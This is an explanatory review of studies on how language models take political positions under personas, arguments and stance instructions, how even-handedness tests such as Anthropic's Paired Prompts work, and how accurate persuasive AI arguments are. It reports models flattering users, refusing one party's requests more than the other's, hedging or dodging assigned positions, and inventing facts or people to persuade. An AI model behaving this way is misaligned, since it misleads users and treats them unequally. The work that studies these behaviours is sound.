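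Models also fill in parts of a persona that the prompt leaves out. In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues specified views on economics and government but not on tradition, and all seven models still became traditionalists when they played the authoritarian right-winger. It is harder to get models to adopt less familiar combinations of views. With the smallest model excluded, models playing an authoritarian left-winger in *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave left-wing answers to about 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. They almost never refused. One Gemma model playing this part rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation, much as a liberal would.

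### Labels, lists of positions and examples

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found much weaker effects from system prompts. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and compared three ways of making a model left-wing or right-wing:

- a label in the system prompt, such as an instruction to answer from a "left" position;
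- the same label followed by positions on nine topics, including immigration, gun control and the death penalty;
- four political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's prompt, placed before the test question as examples.

Labels and lists hardly moved most models, including GPT-4.1. The examples moved them most, mainly on economic questions, and the effect grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine. The exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which moved under all three methods.

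A further check casts doubt on whether the examples shifted the models' politics. In the original questions, "yes" always favoured freedom. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions so that "no" favoured it, most models moved even further, but in the wrong direction. The examples may have made those models more or less likely to say "yes" whatever the question. That would look like a political shift when every question points the same way, but would cancel out in a mixed set. In the final experiment, which mixed both kinds of question and used nine examples, only the two GPT-5 models moved clearly on both scales. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved at all in English. Examples had the largest effect in the first comparison, but there is good evidence of a political shift for only a few models.

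System prompts may have worked so much better for Bućan and colleagues because they tested newer commercial models, whereas eight of the models in the plasticity study were small enough to run on the researchers' own machines. Bućan and colleagues also used personas that were more detailed than a one-word label, which may have helped. *Navigating the digital spectrum* supports both explanations, because longer descriptions pushed its larger models further towards the economic extremes but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Neither explanation fits GPT-4.1 well, since it is a large model and the list of positions gave it plenty of detail.

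The personal freedom score may also understate how far a model moves. The left-wing positions on the list include support for abortion rights, which raises the score, and support for vaccine mandates and gun control, which lowers it. A model that took the left-wing side on every question could therefore leave its total almost unchanged.

### Requests to write for or against

People ask chatbots for essays or speeches more often than for answers to a questionnaire. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 templates for writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. Each issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models that were current in November 2024. A language model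 then labelled each response as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against or a refusal.

GPT-4o-mini followed the requested direction most reliably. It wrote consistently in favour on 167 issues (79%) and consistently against on 197 (93%). These figures may understate how often it complied, because an issue counts only if a single label covers at least half of the texts. If 45% of the texts were labelled "only for" and 45% "mostly for", the issue would not count, even though 90% took the requested side. Of the 45 issues on which GPT-4o-mini did not write consistently in favour when asked to, 33 had no majority label. On the other 12, most of its texts were neutral, refusals or on the wrong side. The list also includes 25 issues, such as murder and white supremacy, on which most people would not want a model to write favourably.

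The model often hedged. When asked to write in favour, it usually mentioned drawbacks too on 77 issues, and when asked to write against, it usually mentioned benefits too on 86. The most common grading error was confusing "only" with "mostly", so how much the model hedged is less certain than which side it took.

The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely unfavourable ones on request (correlation −0.65). This suggests that instructions work less well against a strong default.

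*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no such link when it compared models. When prompts favoured either government power or individual rights, Gemma 3 27B moved the most, although its default support for limiting rights was the second lowest. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least. The two findings are compatible because a model can be easier to steer than other models overall and still move less on the issues where its own default is strongest.

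*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), a bilingual successor to IssueBench, covers 60 issues related to the United States or China, with neutral, positive and negative versions of each in English and Chinese. Its main results contain 6,000 answers per model and language, enough for only one version of each issue with its 100 templates, so they don't show how far a request for or against an issue moves a model.

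On issues related to China, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of purely favourable texts from 6% to 22% for GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3. Researchers who add a stance instruction and change the language at the same time could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Arguments instead of orders

A prompt can also contain an argument without telling the model to agree. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) tested such prompts with the Political Compass propositions. GPT-4 wrote an argument for and an argument against each one. The models chose answers from a scale that Kaur converted to numbers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives average scores when the argument was in the same message as the question.

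| Model | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | +0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.39 | +0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | +0.79 | −0.58 |

Six of the eight averages moved in the direction of the argument. The exceptions were DeepSeek, which barely changed when it read arguments in favour, and Llama, which agreed more after reading arguments against. When Llama answered first and read the opposing argument in a second message, its average fell from −0.29 to −0.62, as expected. These averages measure agreement and have no political direction, because the propositions include both left-wing and right-wing claims.

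Models changed their answers much more readily on some propositions than on others. They shifted easily on whether charity is better than social security and whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation, but held firm on whether their own race is superior and whether anyone is naturally homosexual. Kaur sees a degree of sycophancy in the shifts, but people also change their minds after hearing a good argument, and not necessarily to flatter the speaker.

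In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (January 2026) tried several ways of changing nine models' answers on 24 issues, many of them international disputes, but never told a model to take a side. After asking each question directly, they added an argument against the model's answer, added arguments for both sides, reversed the wording of the question, or translated it into languages of the countries involved.

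Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 issues under at least one method, even though it could not be included in the translation test. Grok-3-mini changed on the fewest issues, five. Across all nine models, the stance never changed in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. A model that keeps its stance is not necessarily neutral, since DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's positions on Tibet and the South China Sea under every method.

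The total for Mistral partly reflects noise, since the model also reversed its answer on 11 issues when the researchers only paraphrased the direct question. Across the methods, too, much of the change may have come from altering the prompt in any way. Opposing arguments changed 45 stances, but arguments for both sides changed 37 and reversed questions 27. If models had simply followed the argument they were given, arguments for both sides should have had much less effect than arguments for one side.

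A model can reverse its stance with only a small change in its answer. GPT-5's first answer to whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring was yes, with corruption and unemployment as contributing causes. After a short counterargument, its answer was no, with corruption and unemployment as main causes and democracy as "a prominent banner". The grader recorded opposite stances, but the two answers gave similar accounts of events with different emphasis.

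### Asking for a centrist

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, published in September 2026, found that a centrist persona produced answers close to the models' defaults, even though the larger models' defaults were left-wing and libertarian. The researchers suggest that the models in effect treat their default as centrist.

With the centrist persona, Gemma 3 27B mostly kept the same views but expressed them more mildly, which is clearer from its individual answers than from its overall positions. It chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 61% of economic statements by default, but for 21% with the persona. The share of its economic answers on the left fell only from 71% to 64%, and the share of its social answers on the libertarian side hardly changed.

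That could mean that the model's idea of a centrist is too left-wing, or that the test, which dates from 2001, would also place a person with mainstream views today in its left-libertarian quarter. Giving the same questionnaire to people who call themselves centrists would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the finding shows that a centrist persona can soften a model's answers without removing their lean.

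### A weak position or a role?

A model that changes sides when told to may have a position, meaning only a stable tendency to favour one side, that is weak enough for a prompt to override. Or it may have no position on the issue, and every answer, including the default, may be a role that the prompt suggests.

A model can follow an instruction to take a side whether it favours its default answer strongly or weakly, just as a lawyer can argue for a client without changing their mind. The large shifts with personas are therefore weak evidence of how firmly a model favours that answer. Role-playing is the simpler explanation for them, especially as models add views that fit the character but appear nowhere in the prompt.

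Resistance to an assigned side is more informative than compliance. The IssueBench results suggest that some default positions still influence the text after a model is told to argue otherwise, which is hard to explain if the model has no tendency of its own. However, the correlation includes issues about crime and hateful ideologies, so part of it may reflect safety training. Mistral's reversals when questions are paraphrased suggest instead that it has no stable position for an argument to overcome. Whether a model has a tendency of its own can therefore vary by model and by issue.

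*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside a model that is related to the default assistant's preferences between tasks. Strengthening or weakening that pattern also controlled the choices of other personas, moving the chance of picking a given task from about 5% to 95% on average. The default assistant and the personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms for making choices, which complicates the idea that the default shows the model's real view and a persona only hides it. The experiment tested choices between tasks, and political positions might work differently.

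To separate the two readings, researchers could give a model a sound argument that executions don't deter murder, then ask it about deterrence and gun control. If the argument itself changed the model's position, its answers should shift mainly on deterrence. A shift to the left on gun control as well would suggest that the model had inferred a liberal character and started to play it. Repeating the test with a nonsensical argument of the same length would show whether the quality of the reasoning matters.

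Another test would be to end the role partway through a conversation and then ask the question without assigning a side. A model with a weak position should return to the same side each time, while one with no position should give answers that depend on how the new question is worded. None of the studies of personas and supplied arguments described here included these tests.

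## Does a model argue both sides equally well?

A model can argue either side on request but make a better case for one of them. On a test that Anthropic published in November 2025, the four best models gave answers of similar quality to opposite political requests at least 94% of the time, and Anthropic's 2026 models score even higher. However, the test uses a model as the grader and scores only single written answers. When an older model had to hold a position in conversation with people, it argued one side of a debate about feminism more directly than the other, and changed more minds when arguing that side.

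### The Ideological Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a person's. The Ideological Turing Test applies this idea to political opponents. Someone who rejects a position writes the case for it, and supporters of the position read it alongside cases written by people who believe it. The writer passes if the supporters can't tell which case is the writer's. A writer who thinks opponents of gun control don't care about victims would probably fail, because few opponents would give that as their reason.

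Anthropic wants Claude to pass this test, but describes a looser version in which Claude presents each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". Supporters then only have to accept the case, not believe that one of them wrote it. Under either version the side's own supporters are the judges, so a case could persuade undecided readers and still fail because it relies on reasons that most supporters reject. It could also fail by conceding too much, which might seem fair to outsiders but would hardly be acceptable to supporters as their own view.

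This standard is hard to apply because it requires willing supporters of every position. Supporters of the same position may also disagree with each other. For example, one person may oppose the death penalty on religious grounds and another because of its cost. Anthropic's published test instead uses a model to grade whether two opposite requests get equally good answers, which is a narrower measure.

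### How Paired Prompts works

Anthropic's researchers built their Paired Prompts test from 60 broad categories of US politics, such as abortion and police reform, according to *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description that accompanies the code. These categories yielded 150 topics, each with two opposing positions. The researchers combined every topic with nine types of task to make 1,350 pairs of requests. Some tasks plainly ask for an argument, with openings such as "argue that" or "write a persuasive essay". Others ask for a funny story, the research behind a position, an evaluation of the evidence or the model's own opinion.

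The model answers both requests in a pair, and the grader then produces three scores:

- **Even-handedness.** The grader reads both answers and decides whether A is better, B is better or they are similarly helpful. For arguments it considers evidence and persuasiveness, including emotional appeal. For stories it considers creativity, execution and how engaging they are, and for explanations it considers thoroughness, clarity and accuracy.
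- **Opposing perspectives.** The grader rates each answer from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer so hedged that its position is hard to find.
- **Refusals.** The grader rates how far each answer avoids doing what the user wanted. Warnings and apologies don't count as refusals if the model still does the task.

The researchers use the probability that the grader gives each option, not just the option it chooses. A pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets a probability of at least 0.5. For the other two scores, they add the probabilities of ratings 4 and 5 for each answer, average the two sums, and apply the same threshold.

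For the pair on Democratic and Republican health policies, suppose that a model writes a confident essay for the Democratic ones, with figures on insurance coverage. For the Republican ones it makes a few general points about choice and keeps adding that critics disagree. The grader might produce these numbers, which are invented:

| What the grader estimates | Democratic essay | Republican essay | Result for the pair |
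|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this essay is better | 0.62 | 0.03 | "Similarly helpful" gets the remaining 0.35, so the pair is not even-handed |
| Probability of a hedging rating of 4 or 5 | 0.04 | 0.70 | The average is 0.37, so the pair does not count as hedged |
| Probability of a refusal rating of 4 or 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | The average is 0.02, so there is no refusal |

The even-handedness score detects the problem, but the hedging score doesn't, because the confident essay lowers the average below the threshold. Paired Prompts measures how often a model treats the two sides unequally, but not which side benefits. A model that scores 95% has about 68 uneven pairs, and it would get the same score whether all 68 favoured Democrats or half favoured each party.

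It is also unclear what a good score for opposing perspectives would be. Anthropic's charts label higher scores as better, and mentioning the other side is often useful in an analysis. But an answer counts toward the score only if it is rated 4 or 5, and at 5 the hedging overwhelms the argument. Someone who wanted a persuasive speech would consider that a failure, and so would most supporters of the position.

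### Results from November 2025 to October 2026

Anthropic published its first results from the automated test on 13 November 2025. A dash in the table means Anthropic gave the figure only in a chart.

| Model | System prompt | Even-handed | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
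| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic regards the top four as about equally even-handed. Only Llama 4, from Meta, treated a large share of the pairs unequally.

Companies have since replaced most of these models. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, so the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. Anthropic attributes the gain to requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals also fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, which may explain part of the improvement, since a model that refuses only one request in a pair has treated the pair unequally.

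Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The highest figure comes from Anthropic's October post, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which gives 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site found that neither the post nor the four other Anthropic pages it checked state the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run.

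The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2025 figures for Claude were measured with the Claude.ai system prompt and the Mythos figures without it, and Anthropic warns that routine updates to the evaluation change the scores of older models. Scores of 98% or 99% also leave little room for improvement. A difference of one percentage point is about 14 pairs, and graders disagree on more pairs than that, so the test can't rank the best models with confidence.

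The Stochastic Parrot, a largely automated website, also ran 36 of its own pairs on two of the new Claude models. One grader, from the Chinese Qwen family, found Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34. The other, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, found each model even-handed on 35. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim, but also with a noticeably lower rate, because the margins of error run from 82% to 100%.

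### When a model refuses only one side

A model treats two parties unequally most plainly when it writes for one and refuses to write for the other. The Stochastic Parrot, a website, found an example when it asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna for an email to a neighbour, ten times in a Republican version and ten times in a Democratic one. The model refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If it were equally likely to refuse either, a gap this wide would occur in about 2% of such experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test used only one request, so it doesn't show that the model refuses Republicans more often in general.

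The example also shows why it matters to test each version more than once. If those rates are right and each version is sent once, the model would refuse only the Republican email about 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). The rest of the time, it would mostly write both emails or refuse both. Anthropic acknowledges that its own evaluation generates new answers on each run and that results may fluctuate.

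Refusing both sides is consistent but may not help the user. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Haiku 5.5 declined in 7 of 24 answers and Sonnet 5.5 in 6, and both declined to give a one-word answer to either side of the same question. That is defensible for a question of value. But if a model refused to write either of two essays, a grader could reasonably call the answers "similarly helpful", so the refusal rate has to appear beside the even-handedness score.

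Some refusals may come from how a company trains its model. One character trait that Anthropic has used in training since early 2024 discourages rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A model with that trait may avoid writing persuasive essays, and if it treats one side's rhetoric as more harmful than the other's, it will more often refuse to argue for that side.

### How far to trust the scores

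Anthropic's main defence of its grader is the 92% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which was higher than the 85% among human graders. High agreement is easy to reach, though, when nearly every pair passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance two graders achieve, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for Claude and GPT-5. Working backwards, chance alone would produce about 82% agreement, roughly what two graders would reach if each passed nine pairs in ten at random:

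(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.55

The two graders therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement. Two Claude models agreed more closely with each other, at 0.76, as one would expect of models from the same company.

Anthropic accepts that the imbalance inflates raw agreement, and replies that the human figure is the fairer comparison. That is reasonable, but people may have disagreed because a conservative and a liberal can read the same two essays and honestly differ on which is stronger. If the standard is whether each side's supporters would accept the case, a test should capture that disagreement, and a grader may be more consistent only because it leaves it out.

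Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the scores Claude gave and those GPT-5 gave. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because there were only six models and Llama 4 scored far below the rest. Its low score could produce a high correlation even if the graders ranked the other five quite differently.

The graders also disagreed most about Llama 4. Besides letting evasive answers through, GPT-5 passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but Anthropic's manual review found one clearly more persuasive or better organised. Claude failed such pairs, which seems closer to the written criteria. Llama 4's 66% therefore partly reflects Claude's strict grading.

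A grader may favor writing from its own company's models, but this matters less here than in most tests because both answers in a pair come from the same model. Claude also scored Gemini and Grok slightly above the Claude models. A political slant in the grader would be a bigger problem. For example, a grader that favored left-wing arguments could rate a weak left-wing essay as equal to a strong right-wing one, and the pair would pass the test.

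Another weakness of the comparison between companies is that only some models had system prompts, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, which is what the test measures. Anthropic replies that it used system prompts where they were public and could not hold everything constant. Gemini ranked first without a system prompt, so a model can do well without one. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting results for its own models both with and without the prompt, which resolves the objection for Claude but not for the older comparison with rivals.

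A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one when nobody specifies a side, so even a perfect score on Paired Prompts would not show that its default answers are balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 both scored well, but they gave extra space to libertarian and left-wing arguments when Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked them plain questions.

Default answers may matter more in everyday use. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who used Claude for the elections wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. An earlier analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Neither post reports how often people request a one-sided essay, but the test weights its nine task types equally, which is unlikely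 to match real use.

Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits, including the focus on current US politics and on one answer to one short prompt. It also published the prompts and grading instructions for others to check. Outside checks are valuable because the companies have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* connects the release to an executive order by President Trump that requires companies doing business with the US government to supply chatbots free from political bias.

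### Defending a position in conversation

An experiment with human participants avoids some of these problems, because a change in their opinions doesn't depend on a grader. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far) before and after the conversation.

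The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. In one group, the system prompt told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, and in another, that it had not gone far enough. The third group talked to a model with no assigned stance. The fourth, a control group, recorded their own views without talking to a model. None of the prompts told the model to persuade anyone. Conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

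| | Told "not far enough" | No assigned stance | Told "too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion, compared with the control group | −0.96 | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the model offered new evidence | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it engaged with the user's own reasons | 85% | 74% | 52% |
| The same, among users who disagreed with the assigned stance | 83% | – | 25% |

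Both assigned stances moved opinions in the intended direction, but the feminist one moved them about two and a half times as far. When the model argued that feminism had gone "too far", it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55%. In the other two groups, it hedged in 56% to 66% and changed the subject in 21% to 27%. The contrast was greatest with users who disagreed. The model addressed their reasons in most conversations when defending feminism, but in only a quarter when criticising it.

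A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also coded these conversational habits from the transcripts. It agreed with a researcher's hand coding 92% of the time on the 19 transcripts both had coded. The coding recorded only whether the model in the conversation offered evidence, not whether the evidence was good. The results on changes in opinion are more reliable because they come from the participants' own answers.

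Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the "too far" stance conflicted with the model's existing tendency, since it moved people towards "not far enough" even when it had no assigned stance. If so, a model would defend a position more coherently when that position is close to what it learned in training, whatever the position's merits.

The opinion figures fit a simple version of this explanation. Telling the model to take a side moved opinions by 0.59 in the feminist direction and 0.75 in the other, relative to the group with no assigned stance, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap between the two sides came mostly from the default conversation, which had already pushed people one way.

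Factors other than the model's lean could also explain the difference. Frantzi and colleagues point out that coherent, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer. Participants may also have felt social pressure to give feminist answers. The instruction could have contributed too, because it told the model to maintain its stance if the stance was "tenable", which allowed it to soften a position that was harder to defend. One test would be to ask skilled human debaters to argue both positions under the same instructions. If they also struggled to argue "too far", the topic would be a better explanation than the model.

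The experiment used one topic and one retired model, so it can't show how today's models would perform. But it shows that an imbalance can appear after several turns of disagreement, and Paired Prompts can't detect that kind of imbalance. Participants' ratings didn't reflect the imbalance, as they found the model's arguments about equally persuasive in all three conversation groups. The model's sycophancy may have helped hide the difference. It was sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, and participants found it more persuasive when it was, although sycophancy had no measurable link to how far they changed their minds.

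### Essays for an assigned position

A model might argue both sides equally well while drawing on the same narrow set of reasons for both. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models with essays that people had written for public debates. Its main collection has 1,039 human essays from 195 New York Times debates, for which the editors had invited several contributors to answer each question.

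In one condition, the models received a human contributor's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of the tone, then wrote an essay from that person's perspective. This is more guidance than most users give. The researchers then looked at the supporting arguments, which are the separate reasons and pieces of evidence for an essay's main claim.

A supporting argument counted as unique if no other in the same group substantially overlapped with it. An argument in a larger group is more likely to have a match, so the calculation used samples of equal size. Suppose a group has six supporting arguments and one of them has two close matches. In a random sample of three that includes this argument, the other two are drawn from the remaining five, and the chance that neither is a match is 3 in 10. This argument therefore counts as 0.3 in the group's average.

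The table compares essays that share the same main argument, so the differences come only from how the writers supported it.

| Writers | Unique supporting arguments |
|---|---|
| People | 41.0% |
| Models given only the question | 9.1% |
| Models told to write varied essays | 22.9% |
| A model writing for different people in turn | 18.4% |

The last figure is an average over the five models, and even the most varied model reached only 22.2%. Assigning a model a particular person's position and background helped, but it still gave many of the same reasons when arguing as different supporters. The human figure may be somewhat high, since editors who invite several contributors probably try to avoid repetition. The comparison covers only 16 debates, because few had enough people and models making the same main argument. Longer essays from the Boston Review showed a similar gap between people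 and models that were given only the question.

In their essays, people more often used a specific case as evidence, such as citing Hurricane Sandy to show that flood protection had been neglected. Models tended to make general statements. Claude, for example, supported a claim about sex offenders with "research indicates" but named no study. Models given only a yes-or-no debate question took a strong stance for or against in 63.4% of their essays, compared with 76.1% of human essays.

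This matters for the Ideological Turing Test because supporters might recognise every reason in a model's essay and still find that it leaves out the one most important to them, particularly if that reason comes from personal experience or a minority tradition. But the figures pool all positions, so we can't tell from them whether one side is affected more than the other.

The results also don't show that the human essays were better, because Kim and colleagues measured variety and say they did not measure quality or factual accuracy. They also ran six automatic evaluators on 550 pairs of essays, each pairing a human essay with a model essay that made the same main argument. Five evaluators rated the model's essay higher in at least 89% of debates, and the sixth, trained on preferences in creative writing, showed no clear preference. The model essays were generated from the question alone,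 without an assigned position. The evaluators are also models, so their ratings are a poor substitute for the judgment of human readers.

All six evaluators also tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unusual ones, though for human essays the creative-writing evaluator's preference was not statistically significant. If the grader in Paired Prompts has the same tendency, it would rate two essays made of familiar arguments highly on its criteria and judge the pair even-handed, even if many supporters on both sides would have argued differently.

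## Does arguing for a side make the answer less accurate?

Most of the checkable claims models make in political arguments are accurate, but the error rate varies widely. In large experiments, prompts that asked for more facts usually lowered accuracy, while an explicit instruction to be truthful raised it. However, the experiments described here fact-checked only one-sided answers, so they don't show how much more accurate a default answer to the same question would have been.

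### Selection, overstatement and falsehood

A one-sided answer can mislead by leaving things out, even if every fact in it is true. For example, a model arguing for abolishing the death penalty might describe several wrongful convictions and omit every case in which a released murderer killed again. Someone who reads only those facts will misjudge the risks. The model can also overstate weak evidence, such as the mixed findings on deterrence, or write something false, such as an invented statistic.

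A model told to persuade will almost certainly select facts that favour its side, because doing so is part of arguing. It is probably also more likely to overstate its case, since speeches and opinion pieces contain fewer caveats than surveys of the evidence. It can also make false claims, because a precise figure or a named expert is a likely continuation of a persuasive essay even when the model has learned no real one that fits. That risk should grow when the assigned position has few well-known facts in its favour, or when the prompt calls for many.

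### Prompts that ask for more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of prompting models to give facts. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for a position the researchers had assigned. The 707 issues were politically balanced.

Every prompt told the model to persuade the user with one of eight strategies. The basic version only asked it to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked it to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, listen before arguing or show that other people agreed. The information prompt asked for lots of high-quality facts and evidence.

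GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, where 100 is completely accurate and 0 is completely inaccurate, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The table shows the share of accurate claims for the two most persuasive models.

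| Model | Information prompt | All other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The information prompt called for good evidence, so the errors more likely came from the number of claims the model made than from an instruction to lie. With this prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it has learned well and start guessing.

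The information prompt was also the most persuasive of the eight. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Pushing a model to supply more facts therefore tended to make it more convincing and less accurate.

Training a model to persuade can also make it less accurate. In one condition, a second model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the user most, and the software sent that reply. This lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the open models. But when Hackenburg and colleagues trained the same models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points and persuasiveness hardly changed.

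Newer models weren't reliably more accurate either. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released more than two years later.

### How false claims add up

When a prompt changes the number of claims as well as their accuracy, the error rate alone understates the effect on the reader. Hackenburg and colleagues identified the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt and training. These contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average for all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Multiplying gives a rough count of the inaccurate claims in one conversation:

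Average: 5.6 × 0.160 ≈ 0.9

Most persuasive: 22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6

The error rate is a little under twice as high, but the user sees about seven times as many inaccurate claims. The user also sees more accurate claims, about 15.5 instead of 4.7, so someone could leave such a conversation believing more true things and more false things than before.

The calculation is only illustrative because it multiplies averages. If conversations with more claims tend to have higher error rates, the true average for an ordinary conversation would be somewhat above 0.9.

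### Whether accuracy depends on the side

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of left-wing and right-wing arguments, a comparison missing from Hackenburg and colleagues' main results. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In the system prompt, the researchers asked for an approach that was "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". The chatbot used GPT-4o and ran a web search when a separate component classified one as necessary.

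The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Sonar, a web-connected model from the search company Perplexity, scored the accuracy of messages from 0 to 100. The table's figures for Canada and Poland are for the standard prompt.

| Contest | More accurate side | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
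| US president | Harris | 22.5 points |
| Polish president | Trzaskowski | 6.3 points |
| Canadian federal election | Carney | About 2 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | No clear difference | About 1 point |

In all three elections, the chatbot was less accurate when it supported the more conservative candidate. Lin and colleagues' regression implies that the US gap shrank from roughly 35 points in the first message to 9 by the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate. The gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write a single reply to 400 of the participants' opening messages, with the pro-Trump replies scoring 49 points lower on average.

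Its cause is less clear. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". For example, a model might have learned more sound arguments for Harris than for Trump. It might also have learned more false claims from Trump's supporters than from Harris's, and repeated them. The candidates' records could matter too, since a model has to stretch the truth further to praise a candidate for a quality that their record contradicts.

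The smaller gaps elsewhere are evidence against the idea that conservative arguments are generally much less accurate. Canada's election also set a conservative against a more liberal opponent, but the gap was about a tenth of the US one. On the ballot measure, the two sides were about equally accurate, with a median score of 90. Much of the US gap probably comes from those two candidates or from how the fact-checking model treated them.

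Lin and colleagues also tried telling the chatbot to avoid facts. If including many facts causes errors, this should have helped, but the average score in Canada fell by 4.7 points. In Poland it fell by about one point, which could be chance. The scores may have fallen because Sonar gave low scores to opinions as well as errors.

### What a model fact-checker can establish

Some of the scored passages, printed in the supplement to Lin and colleagues' paper, show that Sonar did more than check facts. It gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, which it judged subjective and biased. It gave 75 to a pro-Trump passage that said he had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare. Sonar confirmed that he had made the promise but judged the passage incomplete because it left out his earlier contradictory statements.

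Another passage, on school choice, described a woman named Diana Reyes from Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a voucher. It scored 20. Sonar's explanation noted that the passage left out criticism of vouchers, but didn't address whether Reyes existed. If the model invented her, that would be the most serious error in the passage.

These scores therefore reflect a passage's opinions and choice of facts as well as its errors. A passage can lose points for being one-sided even if every claim in it is true, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that 80% of the claims are false. Other low scores did reflect plain errors. For example, Sonar gave 25 to a passage that said Harris supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped by the 2024 campaign.

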